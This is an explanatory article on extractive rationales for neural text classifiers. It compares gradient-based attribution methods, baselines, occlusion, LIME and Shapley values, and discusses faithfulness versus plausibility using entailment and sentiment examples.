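# Rationales for text classifiers: gradient-based and other explanation methods, and how their quality is measured

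## What a rationale is and what it is judged on

A rationale is the part of an input text given as the reason for a classifier's decision. A text classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a text or pair of texts, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for a comment. Most classifiers are now neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly off those numbers. Researchers have therefore built methods that score the words of an input by their influence on the decision and present the top-scoring words as a rationale. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared several such methods on three tasks and concluded that those based on gradients (the rates at which the output changes as the input changes) perform best,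 though what counts as best depends on what a rationale has to do.

An entailment model classifies whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In one example, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The correct label is contradiction, and a person has marked "holds a stick" and "empty-handed" as the words that matter.

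The marks come from *e-SNLI*, a dataset that Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built by giving crowd workers a sentence pair and its label. The workers highlighted the words they considered essential, then explained the label in a sentence, in this case "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." The marked words are a human rationale, produced without a model. They record why a person thinks the label is right, but a given classifier may output "contradiction" because of other words.

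### From a text to a class score

A classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, a widely used model from Google, splits "empty-handed" into "empty", the hyphen and "handed". The classifier then replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. In the base version of BERT, each embedding has 768 numbers.

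The next step depends on the architecture. A convolutional network (CNN) slides windows a few tokens wide over the text and keeps each pattern detector's strongest response, wherever in the text it occurred. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) goes through the tokens in order, often once in each direction, and updates a running summary at each one. In a transformer, the architecture behind BERT and most large language models, each token's vector draws on the vectors of other tokens, in proportions called attention weights. A transformer encoder such as BERT takes in the whole text at once, and developers fine-tune it (continue its training on labelled examples) to output a label. A transformer decoder such as Meta's Llama draws only on earlier tokens and generates text one token at a time, so it classifies by producing a label word such as "contradiction".

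At the output, each class has a raw score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂ and z₃ of three classes into probabilities that add up to one:

p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Suppose the logits for contradiction, neutral and entailment are 4, 1 and 0.5, which gives contradiction a probability of 0.93. If deleting a word lowers the contradiction logit from 4 to 3 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability falls to 0.82. If the contradiction logit had started at 8, the same one-point drop would have lowered the probability by only a quarter of a percentage point. Methods that track probabilities and methods that track logits can therefore assign very different importance to the same word, especially when the classifier is confident.

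### Attributions and rationales

An attribution is a list of scores, one per token, for how much each token contributed to a given output. The output must be specified because each class has its own attribution. For example, "empty" may count strongly for contradiction and against entailment in the same input. A rationale is a subset of the tokens, so deriving one from an attribution requires choosing a cutoff. The literature uses these terms loosely. Attributions are also called saliency scores, heat maps and feature importance, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) groups scores and selected words together as "highlight explanations".

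Most of the methods are post hoc, meaning they explain an already trained classifier without changing it. The alternative is a select-then-predict model, which first chooses a rationale and then predicts from the rationale alone. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) describe such models as faithful by construction, since the part that predicts has no access to the discarded words. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as a post hoc explanation. They point to attention weights, which many researchers took for a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on them.

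Both kinds of rationale consist of words from the input. A free-text rationale is a newly written sentence, like the crowd worker's remark about using hands, and language models can generate these too. Free-text rationales are outside the subject here, but they show a limit of extracted words. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) argue in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that extracted words necessarily fall short on tasks that need background knowledge, such as entailment. In the stick example, the missing step is that holding something occupies a hand. Neither sentence mentions this, so no selection of their words can include it.

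### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg separate two qualities that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and researchers usually measure it as agreement with human annotations.

The stick pair shows how a rationale can match a person's and still be wrong about the model. An entailment model's training data might happen to contain "away" mostly in contradictory hypotheses. The model then outputs "contradiction" for this pair because of "away", and would do the same if the premise were about a dog on a beach. A method that highlights "holds a stick" and "empty-handed" gives exactly the person's rationale, but those words don't explain the model's output. If the method correctly highlighted "away" instead, most readers would assume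 it had failed.

The "away" example is invented, but the weakness it illustrates is real. A cue that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task is called a shortcut, and entailment data contain many. To build SNLI, the dataset that e-SNLI extends, crowd workers wrote one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory hypothesis for each image caption. A quick way to contradict a caption is to negate something in it, or to say that everybody is asleep. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. "Nobody", "no" and "sleeping" were among the strongest signs of contradiction. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language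 Inference* (2026) still lists negation first among the hypothesis-only cues for that label.

That establishes a pattern in the data, but a model given both sentences may not use it, and finding out takes a different experiment. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) replaced every premise with "Something is happening" and tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, which had already been fine-tuned for entailment. It scored 51.4% on hypotheses known to contain giveaway cues and 28.1% on hypotheses without them, while random guessing would score 33.3%. The samples were small, under 300 hypotheses each, but a gap of 23 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

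In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested whether models relied on particular cues. They used a language model to rewrite entailment pairs, removing negation words from the hypothesis while keeping the relation between the two sentences the same. The probability of contradiction fell by 7.9 percentage points on average, and both BERT and RoBERTa met their criterion for relying on the cue. This figure is an upper limit for the effect of negation alone, since the rewriting often removed other cues too. BERT also responded to three other contradiction cues, but RoBERTa did not, although both had trained on the same data. An explanation method that only reproduced correlations in the training data would therefore be wrong about one of the two models.

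A rationale can also be faithful but look absurd. Camburu and colleagues retell a well-known example in which a classifier distinguished documents about Christianity from documents about atheism with 94% accuracy. It relied largely on words in the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", so a faithful rationale for one of its decisions would look meaningless.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, deliberately produced such fragments. They repeatedly deleted the least important word of an SNLI hypothesis as long as the predicted label stayed the same. In one pair, the premise described a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis was "Two man is dancing on the street". When only "dancing" was left, the model still predicted "contradiction", with a probability of 0.71 compared with 0.98 for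 the full sentence, although "dancing" does not contradict the premise. On average, 1.5 words remained. For contradictions, crowd workers who compared these reduced hypotheses with the results of random deletion split almost evenly between the two. This does not show that the model used "dancing" when it had the whole sentence, because a one-word hypothesis is unlike anything in the training data. Feng and colleagues attributed the result to the overconfidence of neural networks on such inputs.

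### Who can judge faithfulness

If people prefer highlights that look sensible whether or not they reflect how the model made its prediction, their approval cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The tests should not use correct labels either, because a method should explain wrong predictions as faithfully as right ones. In experiments, Atanasova and colleagues found that models whose explanations scored high on faithfulness did not necessarily score high on agreement with human annotations, or vice versa.

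This leaves the awkward question of what to compare a rationale with, since a network keeps no record of its reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests lean on three assumptions, none of which they fully endorse:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
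- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

Tests that delete the highlighted words and measure the change in the class score assume that parts of the input contribute independently. This assumption can fail in entailment tasks. For example, "holds a stick" signals a contradiction only when "empty-handed" also appears, so the contribution of each phrase depends on the other.

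They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means a critic can always find some input on which the two diverge. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. This question is more useful to someone choosing a method, though it rules out a single ranking for all cases.

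Even a faithful rationale can mislead. In their follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people read highlighted words as they would a human's reasons, and attribute intentions to the model that it may not have. A reader who sees "holds a stick" and "empty-handed" highlighted infers, without noticing, that someone holding a stick is not empty-handed. The classifier may have used both phrases without making that connection.

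### What rationales are for

Rationales have two main uses, which require different qualities. One is finding shortcuts and other faults before a classifier does harm. A developer reads the rationales for a sample of decisions and checks whether the words in them should decide the label. Only faithfulness matters for this use. A method that favours sensible-looking words is worse than useless, because it will show "holds a stick" where the model used "away", and the developer will pass the model as sound. An implausible rationale is often the valuable one, provided the oddity comes from the model and not the method.

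The other use is justifying a decision to someone it affects. Atanasova and colleagues cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, whose preamble includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. The judge would give weight to a reason the model didn't use, and the defendant would have no chance to contest the model's actual reason.

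Faithfulness also matters more than plausibility when an explanation is used to justify a decision. A layperson must be able to follow the explanation, but an explanation can be easy to follow without being convincing. If the classifier relied on a bad reason, a faithful explanation should not convince the reader. Plausibility is therefore welcome only when the classifier's reasons are good.

Some researchers add a third quality, utility, which is whether an explanation helps people with a task such as checking a claim. Sun treats it as separate from the other two, and Jacovi and Goldberg's first paper shows why with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the classifier when they see highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have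 nothing to do with how the classifier works.

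## Scoring words with gradients

Every deep-learning library can compute gradients because training a neural network requires them, and explanation methods reuse the same procedure. A forward pass runs the text through the network and produces a class score. A backward pass then applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the score down to the token embeddings. These two passes produce a gradient for every token, however long the text is.

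A classifier with only three words is small enough to work through by hand. Let a, b and c equal 1 when a word is present and 0 when it is absent:

score = min(1, 0.8a + 0.6b) + 0.1c

In a detector of negative film reviews, a and b could stand for "dreadful" and "boring", and c for a weak cue such as "plot". With all three words present, the min function caps 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 at 1, and the total score is 1.1. The cap imitates saturation in real networks, where more evidence for a class no longer raises the output once the evidence is strong enough.

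### Plain gradients

Write f(x) for the score of the class to be explained and xᵢ for the embedding of token i. The plain gradient, also called saliency, is

gᵢ = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

In the toy classifier, lowering a from 1 to 0.99 changes the sum inside the cap from 1.4 to 1.392. The sum is still above 1, so the score doesn't change and the gradient for a is 0. The gradient for b is 0 for the same reason, and the gradient for c is 0.1. The plain gradient, (0, 0, 0.1), therefore assigns all the credit to the weakest word, even though deleting "dreadful" and "boring" together would cut the score from 1.1 to 0.1.

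The gradient correctly measures the effect of tiny changes to the input, but most users want to know what each word contributed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call these local and global attribution. They illustrate them with a model in which a saver's capital in ten years is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next pound should go into the second investment. But a saver who put 1,000 pounds into the first and 10 into the second will get 1,050 from the first and 100 from the second.

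Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection for text in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. A gradient predicts the effect of removing a word only if the model is roughly linear between the input with the word and the input without it, and ordinary training doesn't encourage this.

### Gradient times input and guided backpropagation

Gradient times input multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

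sᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ

The result estimates how much the score would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero and the score kept changing at its current rate. It uses the token's actual embedding and keeps the sign, so it can separate words that raise the score from words that lower it. It doesn't fix saturation. In the toy classifier every input is 1, so the attribution scores are again (0, 0, 0.1).

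Gradient times input can also exaggerate an input's contribution. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a unit that outputs zero until its input passes 10 and then outputs the excess. At an input of 10.01, the output is 0.01, but gradient times input gives the input a score of 10.01.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass in networks that use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At each ReLU, an ordinary gradient calculation discards the backward signal if the ReLU's input was negative. Guided backpropagation also discards the signal if the signal itself is negative. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced the method to visualise image networks, where it produced cleaner pictures than an earlier technique. But because it discards negative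 signals, it can miss words that count against the class.

Guided backpropagation's scores can also depend on how a network computes a function. A network can compute the cap min(1, h) as 1 − ReLU(1 − h) or as h − ReLU(h − 1), which are equal for every h. When h is 1.4, guided backpropagation gives (0, 0, 0.1) for the first form. For the second, it gives (0.8, 0.6, 0.1), because it discards the negative signal from the ReLU branch and keeps the signal that bypasses the ReLU. The method is also a poor fit for BERT, which uses a smooth function called GELU in place of ReLU. Software that changes only the ReLUs will return the plain gradient, mislabelled as guided backpropagation.

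### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids saturation by averaging gradients over a whole range of inputs. The user picks a baseline input x′ that stands for absent information, and the method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score for input number i as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

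Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the toy classifier with a baseline of zero, a = b = c = α. The sum inside the cap is 1.4α, which reaches 1 when α is 1/1.4, or 0.714. The gradient for a is 0.8 before that point and 0 after it, so its integral is 0.8 × 0.714 = 0.571. For b the integral is 0.6 × 0.714 = 0.429. The gradient for c is 0.1 throughout, so its integral is 0.1. The scores (0.571, 0.429, 0.1) add up to 1.1, the full score.

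Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores from integrated gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output for the input x and for the baseline x′. This property is called completeness. Integrated gradients also gives the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function, because it uses only true gradients.

Software approximates the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points. With 10 points, the toy scores are (0.56, 0.42, 0.1), which add up to 1.08. With a single point at the input itself and a zero baseline, the formula reduces to gradient times input, as *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) also notes.

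Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that classified questions by the type of answer they needed. Most high-scoring words made sense, such as "how many" for a number. But in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish", the name "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer, which looks like a shortcut.

Completeness does not determine how to divide credit between words that matter only together. Suppose the score is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input. An equal split would also satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Entailment pairs such as the stick example raise the same problem.

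### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT gets a similar result at lower cost. It runs the baseline and the real input through the network and records how much each unit's activation differs between the two. On the way back, its basic rule, called Rescale, replaces the gradient of each nonlinear function with a ratio:

multiplier = (change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's input)

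In the toy classifier, the sum inside the cap rises from 0 to 1.4 and the capped value rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/1.4, or about 0.714. Multiplying it by 0.8 and 0.6 gives 0.571 and 0.429, the same scores that integrated gradients gave.

The match is exact because the toy has only one nonlinear step. The chain rule does not hold for such ratios in general, so DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Ancona and colleagues found it a good approximation of integrated gradients in most of their tests, but it failed on LSTMs, whose gates multiply one signal by another. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, presented gated networks as a strength of the method because it can pass a signal through a gate whose gradient has vanished. Ancona and colleagues' result is the better guide because it shows that multiplication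 breaks completeness, a property DeepLIFT was designed to have. Transformers also multiply signals when they apply attention weights, so the same concern applies to BERT.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score backward through the network. Each unit divides its share of the score among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions to its input. Ancona and colleagues prove that a common version of LRP equals gradient times input when all the nonlinearities are ReLUs, so in that case it fails on saturation in the same way.

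| Method | Passes through the network | Toy scores for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0, 0, 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0, 0, 0.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0, 0, 0.1 or 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 |
| LRP (with ReLUs) | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0, 0, 0.1 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0.571, 0.429, 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients, m steps | m forward, m backward | 0.571, 0.429, 0.1 |

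### Adding attention and activations

Several methods for transformers combine gradients with other quantities from inside the model. AttCAT multiplies each token's vector in every layer by the gradient at that vector, weights the result by the attention the token receives, and sums the results across layers. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) lists several related methods, including one that combines gradients of the attention weights with relevance propagation.

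Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, found that AttCAT failed to pick out "slow" in the negative review "It is very slow." They blame features in the token vectors that have nothing to do with the class, and subtract them with the help of a reference text:

sᵢ = Σ over layers of (attention to token i) × [gradient · (token vector − reference vector)]

The reference is a training example that the classifier gives a probability below 0.001 of being in the class. Contrast-CAT keeps 30 references per class and produces one set of scores from each. For each set, it deletes the top-scoring tokens one by one and measures how far the class probability falls. It then averages only the sets with unusually large drops.

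On four sentiment datasets with BERT, Contrast-CAT's average probability drop after deleting top-ranked tokens was 1.3 times that of the next best method. This comparison favours Contrast-CAT, because it selects its scores with a deletion test and Han and colleagues then evaluate it with another. The 11 rival methods did not include integrated gradients or DeepLIFT. In a more persuasive experiment, references from the same class as the input gave worse results than references from other classes, which suggests that the subtraction itself helps.

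### Turning an embedding-sized gradient into one score

The toy classifier has one number per word, but in BERT each token has a gradient of 768 numbers. Users have to reduce these to a single score, and different ways of doing so can give very different results. For example, in a model with two-number embeddings, a gradient of (3, −3) has a mean of 0, which makes the token look irrelevant. But its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, is 6, and its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, is √18, or about 4.24.

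The mean of the gradient's components reflects how the output changes when every number in the embedding rises by the same small amount, and there is no reason why that change should matter to a language model. The gradient's L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the embedding moves in any direction. Gradient times input doesn't need a mean or norm because the dot product is already one number, but that number also depends on the word's embedding. For the gradient (3, −3), an embedding of (1, −1) gives 6, (1, 1) gives 0 and (−1, 1) gives −6.

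*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) traces all of these reductions to published work. Atanasova and colleagues ran their 2020 comparison with both the mean and the L2 norm, and the choice affected their results.

A norm is never negative, so it also discards the sign. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which the word "eastwood" has the highest score under the L2 norm and the lowest under gradient times input, with integrated gradients in between. These scores are compatible because the output can be very sensitive to a word that pushes it away from the predicted class.

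Signed scores are useful for finding evidence for the predicted class, and absolute scores for finding every word that matters. Some studies combine the two. For example, *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) sums the signed scores within each token and then takes the absolute value of each sum, so positive and negative scores cancel within a token but not between tokens.

### Logits, probabilities and the number of steps

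The user must also decide which output to differentiate. For a two-class model that turns a single logit z into a probability p, the gradients are related by

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × ∂z/∂xᵢ

Taking the gradient of the probability p instead of the logit multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor, p(1 − p). This factor is small when the prediction is confident (about 0.01 at p = 0.99), but it doesn't change the ranking of words by plain gradient. It can change the ranking by integrated gradients, because p varies along the path and points where p is near 0.5 get more weight.

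With three or more classes, even the plain gradient's ranking of words can change between logits and probabilities, because a probability depends on all the logits. A word that raises every logit equally has a positive gradient for the contradiction logit and a gradient of zero for the contradiction probability. Bastings and colleagues mention this as the argument for probabilities, which reflect one class relative to the others. Logits avoid the vanishing factor and are common in practice. For example, *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) uses the L2 norm of the logit's gradient, combined with attention, to look for trigger words that an attacker has planted in a classifier's training data.

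Integrated gradients also requires choosing the number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is too far from that total.

However, a correct sum does not guarantee a better ranking of words. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, raised the number of steps from 50 to 250 for a BERT sentiment classifier. The error in the sum fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but comprehensiveness (the drop in the predicted class's probability when the top-scoring words are removed) rose only from 0.345 to 0.352.

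### Choosing a baseline

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT explain the difference between a classifier's output for a text and its output for a baseline input, so the scores depend on the baseline. If a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.93 and the baseline 0.40, the scores account for the 0.53 difference but not the baseline's 0.40. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline whose score is close to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" and, in some cases, averaging over several baselines.

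An image has a natural candidate in a black picture, but text has no obvious counterpart. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) sets out four options for RoBERTa:

- zero vectors
- the embedding of the mask token, which replaces hidden words during pre-training
- the embedding of the padding token, which fills short texts up to a fixed length
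- the mean of all the embeddings in the vocabulary

Sundararajan and colleagues defend zero vectors as the baseline, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero vector represents a word with no importance. They acknowledge that a sequence of zero vectors is not a valid text. Enguehard argues for the mask token, which the model has learned to treat as a stand-in for any word. Training does not determine where the padding embedding lies, so it may be close to the embedding of a meaningful word.

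Two papers that tested the same sentiment classifier with different baselines show how much the choice of baseline matters. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) used the padding token, and Enguehard used the mask token. The figures below are comprehensiveness scores (higher is better) for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with the top-scoring 20% of words removed.

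| Method | Padding baseline (Sanyal and Ren) | Mask baseline (Enguehard) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.053 | 0.170 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.248 | 0.445 |
| Discretized integrated gradients | 0.310 | 0.384 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | not tested | 0.473 |

Gradient times input uses no baseline, and it scored the same in both set-ups, which suggests that they are comparable. The mask baseline raised the score of ordinary integrated gradients by 0.197 and reversed the order of integrated gradients and the discretized variant, so a ranking of these methods means little unless the baseline is known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution depends on assumptions such as the choice of baseline, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

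### Paths that stay closer to real words

Integrated gradients averages the gradients at points along a straight path from a baseline to the input. Whatever the baseline, the path passes through vectors that belong to no word, because a vocabulary is a finite set of points in the embedding space. For example, there is usually no word halfway between the padding token and "good". Training doesn't ensure that the model behaves sensibly at such points.

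Sanyal and Ren's discretized integrated gradients bends the path towards real words. Starting from the input word, the method searches that word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for an anchor word roughly in the direction of the baseline. It adjusts the anchor so that each of its numbers lies between the input word's and the baseline's, uses the result as a point on the path, and repeats the search from the anchor. The adjusted points are still not real words, but in the DistilBERT test this method cut the average distance to the nearest real word from 0.344 to 0.229. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) instead places evenly spaced points on the straight line, finds the nearest real word to each, and adjusts those words.

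Sanyal and Ren reported that their method did better than ordinary integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Enguehard found that this advantage disappeared with a mask baseline, which suggests that the choice of baseline mattered more than the gaps between words.

Enguehard objects to the straight path for a different reason. It changes every word at once, so the intermediate sentences may no longer mean anything like the original. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time from the mask to its real embedding and keeps the others fixed. It had the highest comprehensiveness in seven of nine combinations. It needs one full run of integrated gradients per word, and processing 2,000 IMDB film reviews with BERT took about five days on a single graphics card.

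That extra computation seems unnecessary. In the toy classifier, raising a from 0 to 1 while b and c stay at 1 gives a score of 0.4, which is also how much the output falls when a alone is deleted. The scores for a, b and c are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.7 instead of 1.1. Enguehard's completeness formula shows that, in general, each word's score, before a rescaling that leaves the ranking unchanged, equals the drop in output when the mask replaces that word. With enough steps, the method therefore ranks words exactly as masking each in turn would. For a 25-word sentence, masking takes 26 forward passes and no gradients, while sequential integrated gradients with 50 steps takes 1,250 forward and 1,250 backward passes.

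### When a mask means "no information"

Madsen and colleagues argue that a mask is a meaningful baseline only if the model has been trained to treat it as missing information. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters. During training, masks replace a random share of the tokens, from none to all of them, and the model learns to restore the missing words. The mask thus comes to represent "no information at this position", and they use it as the baseline for integrated gradients. Decoders such as Llama have no equivalent because they learn only to predict the next token. For them, zero vectors and padding tokens are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they are unlike anything in the training data.

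A baseline that replaces every word with the mask token is unlike the texts BERT is trained on. Pre-training does use the mask token, but masks only about 15% of the tokens in a text, and fine-tuning for classification normally uses no masks.

Training covers the two ends of the path, masks and real words, but not the blends between them, so Madsen and colleagues are wrong to say that the model was trained on every state along the path. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which develops gradient methods for decoders, likewise concludes that integrated gradients can work when the path stays within familiar inputs but performs poorly for large language models. Training on masks helps methods that replace a whole word more, because they use only the ends of the path. Developers can get the same benefit for an ordinary classifier by masking random words during fine-tuning, an approach Madsen and colleagues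 credit to earlier work.

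## Scoring words without gradients

Computing a gradient requires access to the network's internals, but a classifier behind a web interface usually returns only labels and probabilities. Other classifiers, such as decision trees, have no useful gradients. A simpler approach, which works with any classifier, is to remove some words, run the classifier again and compare the outputs. Occlusion, LIME, Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP all do this, but they differ in which words they remove together and how they combine the results.

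The toy detector of negative reviews has only three words, "dreadful" (a), "boring" (b) and "plot" (c), so its scores for every possible removal fit in one table.

| Words kept | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

### Occlusion

Occlusion measures how much the score would fall if a single word were missing and everything else stayed in place:

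sᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i)

A text of n tokens needs n + 1 runs, one for the full text and one with each token removed. In the toy classifier, "dreadful", "boring" and "plot" score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the same as with sequential integrated gradients.

Occlusion involves no randomness, so repeating it gives the same scores, but the scores depend on what replaces the removed word. Atanasova and colleagues used zero vectors. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) used the mask token, except with GPT-2, a decoder that has no mask token, where they used the end-of-sequence token.

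Together, the toy scores fall 0.4 short of the full 1.1 because "dreadful" and "boring" supply some of the same evidence. When either word is removed, the other still supplies that shared evidence, so occlusion credits it to neither. If each word were enough to reach the cap alone, both would score zero. In a long review that repeats its verdict ten times, every word expressing that verdict can therefore have an occlusion score near zero.

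Occlusion makes the opposite error when words affect the output only in combination. Edin and colleagues describe two small models with four inputs that are either present or absent. The first outputs 0.7 if input 1 or input 2 is present, plus 0.3 if input 3 or input 4 is present. The second has "and" in place of "or". Both output 1 when all four inputs are present. Occlusion then gives every input of the first model a score of zero, and gives the inputs of the second 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to twice the output. A classifier that detects a contradiction only when both "holds a stick" and "empty-handed" are present would resemble the second model.

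### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes many words at once and fits a simple formula to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. The procedure picks a random number of words, deletes them and records the classifier's probability for the class. After thousands of repetitions it fits a linear formula

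g = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is still in the text and 0 if it is not. The weights w₁ to wₙ are the word scores. They describe the linear formula that best predicts the classifier's output on shortened versions of this text.

If all eight toy subsets count equally, the best fit is 0.1 + 0.6a + 0.4b + 0.1c. The coefficient for "dreadful" is 0.6 because the average score is 0.95 with the word and 0.35 without it. The formula is off by 0.1 on each of the eight true scores, since a linear formula can't reproduce a cap. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest showing users how well the formula fits.

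In practice LIME gives more weight to texts that keep more of their words. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, show that the weight depends only on t, the fraction of distinct words deleted:

weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²)

The width ν is 0.25 by default. A text with half its words removed still gets half the weight of the full text, so LIME's "local" neighbourhood is wide. With the default sampling and weights, the toy scores converge to about 0.57, 0.37 and 0.17. "Plot" gets 0.17 even though it adds exactly 0.1 to every subset, because the weighted fit attributes part of the interaction between the other two words to it.

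Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width of LIME's kernel. In one of their experiments, the score of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. LIME deletes all copies of a word together, so a repeated word gets one score for all its positions.

LIME runs the classifier 5,000 times by default, whatever the length of the text. Because it deletes words at random, the scores differ each time. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the scores converge with enough samples, and that for linear models and simple decision trees they converge to sensible values. The number of samples that guarantees this in their proof grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. This worst-case bound is far more than most texts need, but a fixed 5,000 samples will still give less stable scores for a long review than for a tweet.

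### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint profit among the players who earned it. For a text, imagine that the words arrive one at a time, in random order, in an initially blank text. Each word's contribution is the change in the score when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over orders of [f(word i and the words before it) − f(the words before it)]

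"Dreadful" raises the score by 0.8 if it is added before "boring" and by 0.4 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.6. "Boring" raises it by 0.6 or 0.2, which averages to 0.4, and "plot" always raises it by 0.1. The three values add up to the full score of 1.1, and the evidence that occlusion left out is split between "dreadful" and "boring".

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties:

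- The scores satisfy completeness, with the blank input as the baseline.
- A feature that is absent from the text gets a score of zero.
- If the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's score does not fall.

The theorem doesn't settle what should stand in for an absent word, so two tools can compute exact Shapley values and still disagree.

Shapley values also don't show how words work together. Edin and colleagues' "or" and "and" models each have four inputs, and the Shapley values are 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15 in both. A user who sees equal scores for two words can't tell whether either word would have been enough alone or both were necessary. Comparing the Shapley values with occlusion scores would show which.

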